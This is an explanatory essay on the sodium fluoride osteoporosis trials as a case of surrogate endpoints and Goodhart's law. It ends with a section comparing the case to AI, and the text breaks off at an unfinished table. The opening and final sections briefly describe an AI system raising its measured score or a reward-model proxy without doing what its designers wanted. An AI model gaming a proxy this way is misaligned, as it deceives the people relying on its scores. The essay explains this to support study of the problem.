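# Sodium fluoride for osteoporosis as an example of Goodhart's law in AI

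## The 1990 trial: denser bones and more fractures

For almost thirty years, physicians gave people with fragile bones sodium fluoride, a salt best known from toothpaste. In March 1990, B. Lawrence Riggs and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic published a four-year randomized trial of it in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The women who took fluoride ended the trial with much denser spines than the women who took a placebo, but they had about as many new spinal fractures and three times as many fractures elsewhere.

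Osteoporosis is a loss of bone mass and structure that makes bones more likely to break, sometimes after a slight fall or no fall at all. It mostly affects women past menopause. Doctors assess it largely by measuring bone mineral density (BMD), the amount of mineral in a scanned area of bone, and use the result to predict a patient's risk of fracture. The skeleton contains two kinds of bone tissue. Cancellous bone, a mesh of thin struts, fills the inside of the vertebrae. Cortical bone, which is dense and solid, forms the shafts of the long bones and the outer shell of other bones.

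The clinical outcome patients care about here is whether they break a bone. Counting fractures takes years and many volunteers, so researchers often rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the clinical outcome in a trial because it is quicker or cheaper to obtain. A surrogate endpoint is a kind of proxy, which is any measure people use in place of the thing they care about. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people make it the target. The fluoride trial is a medical example, and the same problem occurs in artificial intelligence when a system raises its measured score without doing what its designers wanted.

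### Why fluoride looked promising

The body replaces its bone continuously. Cells called osteoclasts dissolve old bone, cells called osteoblasts lay down new bone, and in a healthy adult the two processes roughly balance. The main osteoporosis drugs of the 1980s, estrogen and calcitonin, slowed the dissolving. Neither added much bone overall, as Robert Lindsay observed in *Fluoride and Bone* (1990), the editorial that accompanied the trial. Fluoride instead made osteoblasts multiply, and Lindsay described it as the only agent then able to induce new bone.

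The argument for using fluoride was that people with low BMD break more bones and fluoride raises BMD, so fluoride should prevent fractures. Both premises had good support. Lindsay pointed to recent evidence that bone-mass measurements predict fracture risk. The rise in BMD was even better documented. According to the National Research Council's *Musculoskeletal Effects* (2006), many hundreds of reports had followed the first human trials in 1961, and the great majority recorded an increase at therapeutic doses. BMD also kept rising year after year. But nobody had established whether the bone that fluoride added would resist breaking as well as existing bone.

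Some physicians were still enthusiastic. Pak's 1989 review, *Fluoride and Osteoporosis*, repeated a description of fluoride as the "single most effective agent" for the disease. It also listed the reasons the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved fluoride: stomach and joint complaints, patients who did not respond, and a worry that the new bone might be mechanically defective. But eight national regulators in Europe had approved it before the Mayo Clinic results appeared, as Erviti, Gorricho and colleagues (2017) recount in *Rethinking the Appraisal and Approval of Drugs for Fracture Prevention*.

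The fracture evidence behind this enthusiasm came mostly from studies without proper control groups. One of them, a 1982 study by Riggs's group, suggested a marked drop in vertebral fractures. In the early 1980s the US National Institutes of Health asked for trials that would count fractures directly, and funded two, one at the Mayo Clinic and a smaller one at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit.

### What the Mayo Clinic trial found

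Riggs and colleagues enrolled 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and previous vertebral fractures. They randomly assigned 101 to sodium fluoride and 101 to placebo, and neither the women nor the investigators knew who was taking which. The sodium fluoride dose averaged 75 mg a day, which contains about 34 mg of fluoride. All the women also took 1,500 mg of calcium a day. Sixty-six women on sodium fluoride and 69 on placebo completed the four-year trial.

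Fluoride increased BMD where cancellous bone is plentiful, as its advocates had predicted. Compared with placebo, median BMD rose by 35 percent in the lumbar spine, 12 percent in the femoral neck and 10 percent in the trochanter, the bony prominence just below the neck. It fell by 4 percent in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone that is mostly cortical. All four differences were statistically significant.

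Erviti and colleagues give the four-year gain in spinal bone density as 8.2 percent, which is inconsistent with a gain of 35 percent over the same period. Their figure is probably an annual rate, since 35 percent spread evenly over four years is a little under 9 percent a year.

Riggs and colleagues counted 163 new vertebral fractures on fluoride and 136 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. Later accounts differ on which group had the higher risk. Erviti and colleagues report a relative risk of 0.85, slightly lower on fluoride, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.2. Either way, the 35 percent gain in density did not detectably protect the spine. Outside the spine, there were 72 fractures on fluoride and 24 on placebo, a significant difference. Side effects, mainly stomach trouble and leg pain, forced a dose reduction in 54 women on fluoride and 24 on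 placebo.

In an editorial, Lindsay called the drug neither effective nor safe for postmenopausal osteoporosis at this dose. Lindsay added that the bone mass fluoride restores, whatever the dose or preparation, "cannot be taken as a surrogate measure for reduction of the ...".

### What counted as a fracture

The totals of 72 and 24 count fractures, and one woman could have more than one. *Fluoride Exposure and Risk of Bone Fracture*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1993 book on ingested fluoride, reports that the 72 fractures in the fluoride group occurred in 61 women and the 24 in the placebo group occurred in 24 women. So about 60 percent of the fluoride group broke or cracked a bone outside the spine, against 24 percent of the placebo group, a ratio of 2.5. The ratio of 3.1 that the National Research Council later calculated compares fractures per year of participation.

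Most of the 72 were incomplete fractures, cracks that do not pass through the whole bone. Riggs and colleagues found these by X-raying women who reported sudden leg pain. The excess of complete fractures was smaller. Lindsay put their rate at about twice that on placebo, and the National Research Council calculates a rate ratio of 1.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.2. There were too few complete hip fractures to show whether fluoride raised the risk. The estimated risk was 2.3 times that on placebo, with an interval from 0.6 to 8.8. An earlier multicentre study, *Incidence of hip fractures in osteoporotic women* (1987), had found no sign that fluoride increased hip fractures, with 1.6 per hundred women a year on fluoride and 1.9 among a subset of the same patients before treatment.

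The investigators in Detroit objected to combining the two grades of fracture. In *A Randomized Trial of Sodium Fluoride as a Treatment for Postmenopausal Osteoporosis*, Kleerekoper, Peterson and colleagues (1991) reported on 84 women who took the same dose of fluoride or a placebo, again with calcium. New vertebral fractures occurred at a rate of 961 per thousand person-years on fluoride and 723 on placebo, a difference that was not significant. Every six months the team gave each woman a radionuclide bone scan, in which a tracer collects wherever bone is unusually active. "Hot spots" appeared in the legs at a rate of 936 per thousand person-years on fluoride and 302 on placebo.

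Kleerekoper and colleagues thought these hot spots were the same lesions that the Mayo Clinic team had called incomplete fractures. None of the hot spots became a complete fracture, and it was uncertain whether they were a toxic or a beneficial effect. In the Mayo Clinic data, complete and incomplete fractures occurred at almost entirely different sites. Kleerekoper and colleagues saw no biological reason to combine the two, and argued that neither trial showed an excess of complete fractures outside the spine.

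This objection has some force. X-raying only the women in pain could miss lesions unevenly, and the Detroit scans suggest that it would, since 16 of the 28 fluoride patients with hot spots in the legs had pain there, compared with only one of the eight such placebo patients. But every woman was scanned, whether or not she had pain, and the scans still showed a threefold excess. The lesions were therefore a real effect of the drug, whatever they are called. The Detroit trial was too small to outweigh the Mayo Clinic trial on complete fractures. It enrolled 84 women instead of the planned 110, only 23 finished the full 48 months, and 13 women on fluoride had a nonvertebral fracture against seven on placebo. "Tripled" is accurate when fractures of all grades are counted, but "roughly doubled" is closer for complete fractures.

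The definition of a vertebral fracture is also a convention. Kleerekoper and colleagues counted a fracture whenever a vertebra lost at least 15 percent of its height on X-ray. Only about a third of the vertebral fractures that radiologists diagnose cause symptoms, according to Erviti and colleagues.

### How bone can gain mineral and lose strength

BMD measures how much mineral lies in the path of a scanner's beam. Bone strength also depends on how the mineral crystals form, how well they bind to the protein around them and where in the skeleton the bone lies, all of which fluoride alters.

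Bone mineral is mostly hydroxyapatite, a calcium phosphate that contains hydroxyl groups (an oxygen atom joined to a hydrogen atom). Fluoride ions replace some of these groups and turn the mineral into fluorapatite. Researchers expected fluorapatite to make bone stronger because it dissolves less readily in acid, but human studies did not confirm this. The substitution changes the size and shape of the crystals, which may weaken their bond with the surrounding protein.

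Osteoblasts build new bone by first laying down osteoid, a soft protein matrix, which mineral then hardens. In *Histomorphometric Analysis of Iliac Crest Bone Biopsies in Placebo-Treated Versus Fluoride-Treated Subjects*, Lundy, Stauffer and colleagues (1995) examined hip-bone samples from 43 women on fluoride and 35 on placebo, all from the Mayo Clinic trial. They timed the hardening with tetracycline, an antibiotic that leaves a fluorescent line wherever bone is mineralizing. In the women on fluoride, the delay between laying down matrix and mineralizing it had grown ninefold by the second biopsy. After four years, every woman on fluoride had ragged borders between soft and hard bone. This is osteomalacia, in which bone softens because it fails to mineralize, and it occurred despite the calcium supplements. Lundy and colleagues could not say whether fluoride blocked the hardening directly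 or had stimulated so much growth that calcium ran short.

The evidence that fluoride produces poorly mineralized bone is stronger than the evidence for the common claim that it produces poorly layered bone. Lindsay had suggested that bone formed under fluoride is somewhat disorganized, more like the woven bone of an immature skeleton than the layered bone of an adult. Kleerekoper and colleagues thought it was woven at first and that layered bone gradually replaced it. But when Lundy and colleagues examined their bone samples under polarized light, they saw a normal layered pattern in every fluoride patient, however long the treatment.

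Cancellous bone in the spine gained mineral while the cortical shaft of the radius lost it, and limb bones get much of their strength from cortical bone. This would fit a pattern of more fractures in the limbs but not in the spine, but the evidence for a general loss of cortical bone is mixed. In the Detroit trial, forearm density fell somewhat faster on fluoride, though not significantly. Lundy and colleagues found that the cortex of the hip bone had grown thicker on fluoride without becoming significantly more porous.

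Mechanical tests, many of them on animals, suggest that bone treated with fluoride tends to gain strength under compression and lose it under tension. A vertebra mostly bears compression, whereas a leg bone bends, which stretches one side of it. One comparison in minipigs, which the National Research Council thought likely to show the true effect, found that "in bone with higher volume, there was less strength per unit volume". Everyday loading also causes tiny cracks, which the body repairs by replacing the damaged bone. Lundy and colleagues proposed that slow mineralization could contribute to the leg lesions by delaying this repair, but they said their study could not test the idea.

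The spine may have failed to benefit for reasons other than defective new bone. Lindsay asked whether adding mass to a skeleton whose struts had already snapped could restore its strength. Kleerekoper and colleagues raised the possibility that some women began with so little bone that even nearly doubling it would leave them below the level at which vertebrae fracture. Either account could explain a lack of benefit, but the treated women also had more fractures in their limbs, and explaining those requires some damage from the drug itself.

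### The dispute over dose and preparation

Defenders of fluoride replied that the trial had used too high a dose in the wrong form. In August 1990 the journal printed letters on the subject under the title *Effect of fluoride on postmenopausal osteoporosis* (Kanis, Mallette and colleagues, 1990). The first letter accepted that the trial was properly controlled, but argued that aspects of its design may have magnified the risks and minimized the benefits.

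Independent evidence supports the charge that the dose was too high. The body absorbs more fluoride from the plain tablets the Mayo Clinic used than from coated capsules. Using biopsies taken by Lundy's team, the National Research Council estimated that fluoride in the treated women's bones rose from about 1,700 to about 12,000 mg per kilogram of bone ash over four years. The 1993 chapter puts the later stages of skeletal fluorosis, a disease of chronic fluoride poisoning with joint pain and calcified ligaments, at 7,500 to 8,000 and above. In one study of rats, bone grew stronger up to about 1,200 mg per kilogram and had lost the added strength by 6,000 to 7,000, though other animal studies have not firmly established such a peak.

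BMD was a poor guide to choosing a safer dose. *Fluoride therapy for osteoporosis* (1991), a review of doses from 15 to 43 mg of fluoride a day, found that spinal density rose faster at higher doses, although the correlation was modest (r = 0.34). A physician who chose the dose to get the best scan would have had a reason to prescribe more fluoride.

Riggs's group later accepted part of the criticism. They kept some of the women on fluoride for another two years, during which spinal BMD kept rising at a steady rate, and then reanalysed the results. Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues' *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women* (1994) singled out rapid gains in spinal BMD and large rises in blood fluoride, and concluded that lower doses might moderately reduce vertebral fractures. This is only a suggestion, because nobody had randomly assigned the women to gain bone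 quickly or slowly, and almost a third of those whose blood fluoride rose gained no spinal density.

Charles Pak's group in Texas tested a gentler regimen. Their patients took 25 mg of slow-release sodium fluoride twice a day for twelve months, stopped for two, and then repeated the cycle, with calcium citrate throughout. *Slow-release sodium fluoride in the management of postmenopausal osteoporosis* (1994) reports interim results from the trial, which 110 women had entered. On fluoride, spinal mineral content rose by 4 to 6 percent per cycle and the radius lost no bone. New vertebral fractures averaged 0.057 per patient per cycle on fluoride and 0.204 on placebo, and no woman had a hip fracture.

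*Is sodium fluoride effective for advanced osteoporosis?* (OBG Management, 2002) summarized a later trial of slow-release fluoride in 85 women aged 65 or over. The women who took fluoride had about a third of the control group's risk of vertebral fracture (0.32, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.73), although BMD did not differ significantly between the groups. In the Mayo Clinic trial, fluoride had greatly increased density without protecting the spine. If both results are right, BMD overstated fluoride's benefit in the Mayo Clinic trial and understated it in the later one.

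In 2000 Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, combined eleven randomized trials with 1,429 participants. Cochrane's *Fluoride can increase bone mineral density at the lumbar spine* estimated that fluoride raised spinal BMD by 8.1 percent more than control after two years and 16.1 percent more after four. The relative risk of a new vertebral fracture was 0.87 at two years and 0.90 at four, neither distinguishable from no effect. The relative risk of a nonvertebral fracture was 1.20 at two years, also indistinguishable from no effect, but 1.85 at four years (confidence interval 1.36 to 2.50). The reviewers concluded that raising the dose increases nonvertebral fractures and stomach complaints without reducing vertebral fractures.

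The four-year figure for nonvertebral fractures comes from only four trials, which the National Research Council compared. One of them, *The effect of sodium monofluorophosphate plus calcium on vertebral fracture rate* (1998), tested a low dose of a different fluoride salt and reported fewer vertebral fractures than with calcium alone.

| Trial | Fluoride per day | Preparation | Women enrolled | Relative risk of nonvertebral fracture (95% interval) |
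|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monofluorophosphate trial, 1998 | 20 mg | Monofluorophosphate | 200 | 1.1 (0.5–2.4) |
| Pak's slow-release trial, final report 1995 | 23 mg | Slow-release, in cycles | 110 | 0.6 (0.2–2.5) |
| Henry Ford Hospital, 1991 | 34 mg | Sodium fluoride, daily | 84 | 1.5 (0.7–3.5) |
| Mayo Clinic, 1990 | 34 mg | Plain sodium fluoride, daily | 202 | 2.5 (1.7–3.7) |

The risk looks higher at the higher dose, but the low-dose trials also used other preparations, so we can't tell whether the amount of fluoride or the speed of its absorption made the difference. The low-dose trials' intervals are also wide enough to include a doubling of risk. The Mayo Clinic trial dominates the average, and its figure combines complete and incomplete fractures. A simple weighted average of the four rows is very close to Cochrane's 1.85. With the Mayo Clinic's figure for complete fractures alone,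 1.6, the average drops to about 1.4, with an interval from roughly 1.0 to 1.9. The Detroit group's complaint about what counts as a fracture therefore affects the pooled estimate as well as the original trial.

In 2005 the European Food Safety Authority used fractures in trials of postmenopausal women to set an upper limit of 7 mg of fluoride a day for adults in the general population, about a fifth of the Mayo Clinic dose (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025, *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water*). A large trial of low-dose, slow-release fluoride could have settled the argument about treatment. The National Research Council suggests that drug companies did not pursue this because fluoride occurs naturally and no company could patent it.

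## When a surrogate endpoint can replace the outcome

The argument for fluoride is that a drug that raises BMD should prevent fractures. This holds only if three things are true. Women with lower density must break more bones than women with higher density. Density must itself affect the risk of fracture, so that raising a woman's density makes her less likely to break a bone. And the drug must not raise the risk of fracture in some other way.

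In 1990 physicians had good evidence only that patients with lower bone density break more bones. Researchers establish this association by scanning many women and recording who later breaks a bone. Such studies are weaker evidence that low density causes the fractures, since women with thin bones also tend to be older and frailer and to fall more often. They provide no evidence about a drug's other effects, because the women in them are not taking it.

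### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice published the first formal definition of a surrogate endpoint. Under this definition, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, the requirement is:

P(S | Z) = P(S) if and only if P(T | Z) = P(T)

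P(S | Z) is the distribution of the surrogate among patients who received treatment Z. In the fluoride trial, the left side would mean that fluoride did not affect bone density, and the right side would mean that it did not affect fractures.

Prentice also gave operational criteria, which researchers can check against trial data. DeMets, in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, lists two that together are sufficient:

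- P(T | S) ≠ P(T). The surrogate is informative about the outcome.
- P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome, so the surrogate fully captures the treatment's effect.

BMD is informative about fractures, but it fails the requirement to capture fluoride's full effect on them. If fracture risk depended on density alone and fell steadily as density rose, the women on fluoride should have had fewer fractures than the women on placebo, because fluoride raised their density at the hip and spine. Instead, they had three times as many fractures outside the spine. At any given density, then, the women on fluoride must generally have been at higher risk than the women on placebo.

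Prentice's definition is weaker than it looks because it concerns only whether an effect exists, not its direction. Fluoride changed both BMD and the number of nonvertebral fractures, so a test on BMD would have correctly indicated that fluoride affected those fractures, but not whether it reduced them.

*Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models* (2022) describes how researchers usually check whether a surrogate captures all of a treatment's effect on the outcome. They fit one regression to estimate that effect and a second that adds the surrogate as a variable. If the surrogate captures the whole effect, the treatment's coefficient should be zero in the second regression.

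The result can be hard to interpret because a woman who reached a given density on fluoride probably started with thinner bone than a woman who had the same density on placebo, and she may break more bones for that reason alone. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* makes the general point that adjusting for a surrogate in a regression is not the same as controlling it in an experiment. The comparison of total fractures in the Mayo Clinic trial does not have this problem, because random assignment made the two groups similar at the start.

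Full capture is a strong assumption for any single measurement. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out that it rules out both a direct effect of the treatment and an effect through an unmeasured variable, and they consider it more plausible for several measurements together. The US Food and Drug Administration already requires more than density measurements from makers of osteoporosis drugs. According to *Bone Strength and Surrogate Markers* (2012), every registration trial must also provide evidence that the bone looks normal under the microscope, partly because researchers reported woven bone and excess osteoid with fluoride. The Mayo Clinic biopsies support only the concern about osteoid, but that would have been enough to signal a problem.

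### Where the causal chain can break

In a 1996 figure, Thomas Fleming and DeMets showed four ways a surrogate can mislead. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reprints the figure, and Fleming and Powers's review *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (2012) gives examples of each way.

The surrogate may be a sign of the disease rather than a cause of the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV who have low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to infect their babies. But the amount of virus in the mother drives both the cell count and the infections, so a drug that raised the count late in pregnancy would not protect the baby.

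The disease may also cause harm through several pathways while the treatment affects only the one that the surrogate measures. In a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines, one scored higher on two leading antibody measures but prevented only 58 percent of cases, while the other prevented 85 percent. The more protective vaccine probably worked partly through antibodies to other components.

A surrogate can make a useful treatment look useless if the treatment works through a pathway the surrogate doesn't measure. Interferon reduced serious infections by 70 percent in patients with chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, without detectably changing how well their cells killed bacteria. The investigators had seriously considered using bacterial killing as the main endpoint.

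Finally, the treatment may have effects that are unrelated to the disease and that the surrogate does not measure. The nonvertebral fractures seen with fluoride fit this pattern best, because the drug altered bone crystals and delayed mineralization, whereas osteoporosis removes bone. The lack of benefit in the spine is harder to classify. If fluoride added bone mass without repairing broken struts, it treated one disease pathway and left another untreated. But if the new bone was defective, the drug itself again caused the harm.

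### The surrogate paradox

In the limbs, BMD improved while the outcome deteriorated. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. They showed that several earlier sets of criteria for surrogates did not rule it out. The paradox can occur even when the surrogate causes better outcomes.

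*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed in 2013 for judging the danger of relying on a surrogate. They ask whether the treatment might harm the outcome directly, without going through the surrogate, whether a third factor might explain the link between the surrogate and the outcome, and whether the treatment might change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on the surrogate. Fluoride is a case of direct harm, and CD4 counts in pregnancy are a case of a third factor.

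The least intuitive possibility is that a drug raises bone density in some people, while higher density lowers fracture risk in others. Suppose a drug raises density by 3 units in half of patients, but their fracture risk does not depend on density. In the other half, it lowers density by 1 unit, and each unit of density reduces fracture risk by 2 percentage points. On average, the drug raises density by 1 unit, and each unit of density lowers risk by 1 percentage point. But the drug does not change the first group's risk and raises the second group's by 2 points, so it raises risk by 1 point on average.

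A drug can improve a surrogate and still worsen the outcome, even when the two are highly correlated. Correlation describes differences between patients, so it can persist when a drug harms all of them equally. If fluoride had multiplied every treated woman's fracture risk by the same factor, treated women with dense bones would still have had fewer fractures than treated women with thin bones, and the correlation within each group could have stayed just as strong.

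Fleming and Powers describe a trial in which a treatment improved the surrogate but worsened the outcome. The Normal Hematocrit Trial compared a standard and a high dose of Epogen, which stimulates red blood cell production, in 1,233 patients with end-stage kidney disease. Across the two groups, patients whose hematocrit (the share of blood volume that red cells occupy) was ten points higher had a 30 percent lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit, but it also increased the rate of death or heart attack by 30 percent, partly by promoting blood clots.

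*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives one set of three conditions under which the paradox cannot occur. First, within each treatment group, patients with higher values of the surrogate must have better outcomes. Second, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upward, not just its average. Third, at every value of the surrogate, treated patients must do better than untreated ones. Fluoride fails the third condition, which compares treated and untreated patients with the same bone density.

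*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that researchers can test with observed data. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes such conditions as sufficient and almost necessary. But to learn how treated patients fare at a given bone density, researchers need fracture counts from people who took the drug, and a surrogate is supposed to replace those counts.

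### A worked example

A simple equation separates what fluoride did through density from what it did by other routes:

total effect on log fracture risk = a × b + c

Here a is the drug's effect on density, b is the effect of density on the logarithm of fracture risk, and c is the drug's effect on that logarithm by all other routes. Logarithms turn risk ratios, which multiply, into effects that add. The calculation is illustrative, because nobody measured b or c in the Mayo Clinic trial.

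Density in the femoral neck rose by 12 percent, so a is 1.2 in units of 10 percent. If b is −0.5, each 10 percent of added density cuts fracture risk by about 39 percent. This is close to the common rule of thumb that risk doubles with each standard deviation of density lost, if a standard deviation is about 14 percent. Density alone would then contribute 1.2 × −0.5 = −0.6, a predicted risk ratio of about 0.55, so the women on fluoride should have had a little over half as many fractures as the women on placebo.

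Patients given fluoride had three times as many fractures outside the spine. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, and the gain in bone density should have lowered the log risk by 0.6, so c, the contribution of fluoride's other effects, must be 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7. On these assumptions, those other effects multiplied the risk by about 5.5, and the gain in density offset part of that increase.

The result depends on b and on which fractures one counts. The rate of complete fractures was only 1.9 times that on placebo.

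| Assumed b | Risk ratio predicted from density alone | c needed for three times as many fractures | c needed for 1.9 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.55 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| −0.25 | 0.74 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Even if added density did not strengthen bone, c would have to be positive. Measuring a different bone does not remove the problem either. Density in the shaft of the radius fell by 4 percent, but with b at −0.5 that loss predicts a risk ratio of only about 1.2. In the spine, however, the unchanged fracture rate is compatible with b and c both being close to zero.

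A single trial measures *a* and the total effect, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, *b* and *c*. The Mayo Clinic trial could not have determined them separately, however carefully it was run.

### Antiarrhythmics, strontium and odanacatib

The best-known parallel to fluoride is the use of encainide and flecainide after heart attacks. Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are at higher risk of sudden death, so physicians gave them these drugs to suppress the irregular beats. More than 250,000 Americans a year received the drugs before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared them with placebo. According to DeMets, when the investigators stopped both drugs early, 56 patients on the drugs had died, 33 of them suddenly, compared with 22 on placebo, 9 of them suddenly. In the worked example's terms, the drugs improved the surrogate as intended but had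 a large harmful c. Fleming and Powers attribute the deaths to probable off-target effects that the count of irregular beats did not capture.

Part of the problem with strontium ranelate, an osteoporosis drug that reached the European market in 2004, was how bone density is measured. The drug deposits strontium in bone, and a density scanner infers the amount of mineral from how strongly the bone blocks X-rays. Strontium (atomic number 38) blocks more of the beam than calcium (atomic number 20), so the scanner overestimates density, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Relationship between Change in Bone Mineral Density of Lumbar Spine and Risk*. Some of the apparent gain in density was therefore an artefact. The paper also cites an analysis of strontium trials that found no relationship between the change in spinal bone mineral density and the frequency of fractures.

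Strontium did reduce some fractures. Erviti and colleagues, who are sceptical of most osteoporosis drugs, accept that it reduced vertebral fractures identified on X-rays, but consider any benefit at the hip questionable. The reduction in nonvertebral fractures as a whole was barely significant and depended on counting broken ribs and breastbones, which doctors don't usually regard as osteoporotic. The inflated scans made a modestly effective drug look better than it was. In January 2014 a safety committee of the European Medicines Agency recommended that doctors stop using strontium for osteoporosis, but the agency's main medicines committee chose to restrict it instead.

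Odanacatib failed even though the rise in BMD correctly predicted fewer fractures. The drug blocks an enzyme that osteoclasts use to break down bone. In a large trial it raised BMD and reduced spine and hip fractures, but it also increased the risk of stroke, and its developer, Merck, abandoned it in 2016. This was not the surrogate paradox, because the drug did reduce fractures, the outcome BMD stood in for. Counting fractures directly would not have revealed the strokes either. Fractures are only part of what matters to a patient, and researchers have to check separately for harm outside the skeleton.

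### Evidence from many trials

One trial cannot separate b from c, so researchers compare the results of many. A surrogate has trial-level surrogacy when, across many trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. In *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*, Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026) contrast this with individual-level association, the link between surrogate and outcome across patients after adjusting for treatment. They note that the association is often strong across patients but much weaker across trials.

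The analysis plots each trial as one point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on the horizontal axis and its effect on the outcome on the vertical axis. If c is similar in every trial, the points lie near a line with slope b, and researchers can use the line to predict a new drug's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate. If c varies from drug to drug, the points scatter and the prediction is poor. Two points always lie exactly on a line, so estimating the scatter takes many trials. Each trial also has to be large enough to measure the treatment's effects accurately.

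Statisticians summarize the fit with R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that is explained by effects on the surrogate. No regulator has officially set a minimum R². Ge and colleagues used the thresholds of a team that had proposed a surrogate for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. To count as fully validated, a surrogate needed one of two R² estimates to be above 0.8 and neither to be below 0.7. In Ge and colleagues' simulations, these estimates averaged only about 0.7 when the true value was 0.95, so a good surrogate could fail the test. Increasing the number of trials from 10 to 30 did not reliably make the estimates more accurate.

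Convincingly validating a surrogate can require a lot of evidence. Fleming and Powers describe an analysis of blood pressure presented to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2005. It used studies with 500,000 patients in total and examined several classes of drug separately. Effects on blood pressure predicted effects on stroke very well, on heart attacks and deaths less well, and on heart failure poorly, so a surrogate can be good for one outcome and bad for another. BMD was formally qualified as a surrogate endpoint only on 19 December 2025, according to IFP's *Proxy Praxis*.

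Researchers examine drug classes separately because each class can have its own c. Statins had given good evidence that improving blood lipids prevents heart disease. Torcetrapib, which works by a different mechanism, improved lipids further when added to a statin, but investigators stopped its main trial early because more patients taking it were dying. It raised blood pressure, which may explain the extra deaths. Similarly, a graph built only from drugs that slow bone loss would not have shown what fluoride does to bone mineral.

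## Which form of Goodhart's law the fluoride case shows, and how far it resembles AI

A drug can raise a proxy and still fail at the goal for several different reasons, and the usual wording of Goodhart's law covers them all. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms, which Garrabrant had first outlined in 2017:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing whatever scores highest on the proxy also favours lucky noise.
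- Extremal: pushing the proxy up moves the system into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: someone acts on the system to raise the proxy, and the action itself breaks the link between proxy and goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with aims of its own, exploits the fact that people rely on the proxy.

Fluoride fits the causal form best. The extremal form may explain part of the harm, depending on who is right about the dose.

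### Noise and strategy

Suppose a score M is the sum of the goal G and some independent noise, that both are normally distributed, and that both average zero. Someone who picks a case with a high score should then expect:

expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

If the noise varies as much as the goal, half of any apparent gain is luck, but a higher score still means a better expected result. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this formula for AI training and point out that such noise cannot by itself make the goal fall as the proxy rises.

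Other kinds of noise do more damage. The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) considers heavy-tailed errors, in which huge mistakes are much more common than under a normal distribution. Strong selection on the proxy can then bring no gain, but the expected result is never worse than a random choice as long as the errors are independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and construct a case in which the goal falls to its minimum, because the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is low.

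The women on fluoride had more limb fractures than the women on placebo, so independent noise cannot explain the result. Calling it an error that depends on the goal only restates that the drug did harm. Other randomized trials also found the gain in density, so it was not a chance result.

The adversarial form does not fit the fluoride case, because bone has no aims and does not change its behaviour when a doctor scans it. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this form with a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A drug company could in principle favour compounds that look good on a scanner, but fluoride could not be patented, so it offered little incentive to do this.

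### The wrong route or too high a dose

Among untreated people, low bone density is associated with more fractures, and Mazzoli, Rothman and Vinceti (2025) still list it among the conditions that accompany higher risk. A physician who selected women with dense spines would find fewer fractures among them. The relationship failed when physicians used a drug to raise density, so the causal form of Goodhart's law fits.

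Manheim and Garrabrant describe several causal versions of Goodhart's law. The closest to fluoride is metric manipulation, in which someone sets the measure directly and leaves everything else alone, like a teacher who changes grades without teaching anything. The spine results look much like this, since density rose by 35 percent without detectable protection against fractures. Strontium is a purer example, because part of the apparent density gain existed only on the scan. Fluoride added real mineral, but it also altered bone quality, which the National Academies describe as the skeleton's material properties unrelated to density.

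Pure metric manipulation would leave bone strength unchanged, so it cannot explain the extra fractures in the limbs. Those require a harmful side effect, represented by c in the earlier worked example. The causal form of Goodhart's law explains why a gain in density stopped indicating a gain in strength, but some bones became weaker because the drug was toxic.

The fluoride case can be read as extremal Goodhart if, as critics complained, the Mayo Clinic dose was too high. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this form can arise. People may have learned a simplified rule that is roughly right in the ordinary range but increasingly wrong outside it, or the system may work differently beyond some boundary, as the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

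The amount of fluoride in the bone became extreme, well into the range of skeletal fluorosis, but bone density did not. A woman whose spinal density started 30 percent below that of a healthy young adult would still be about 5 percent below it after a gain of 35 percent. So the extremal reading works only if "extreme" refers to the condition of the bone and not to the value of the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant's wording allows either meaning.

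The two readings lead to different expectations:

| Comparison | If the route was wrong (causal) | If the dose was too high (extremal) |
|---|---|---|
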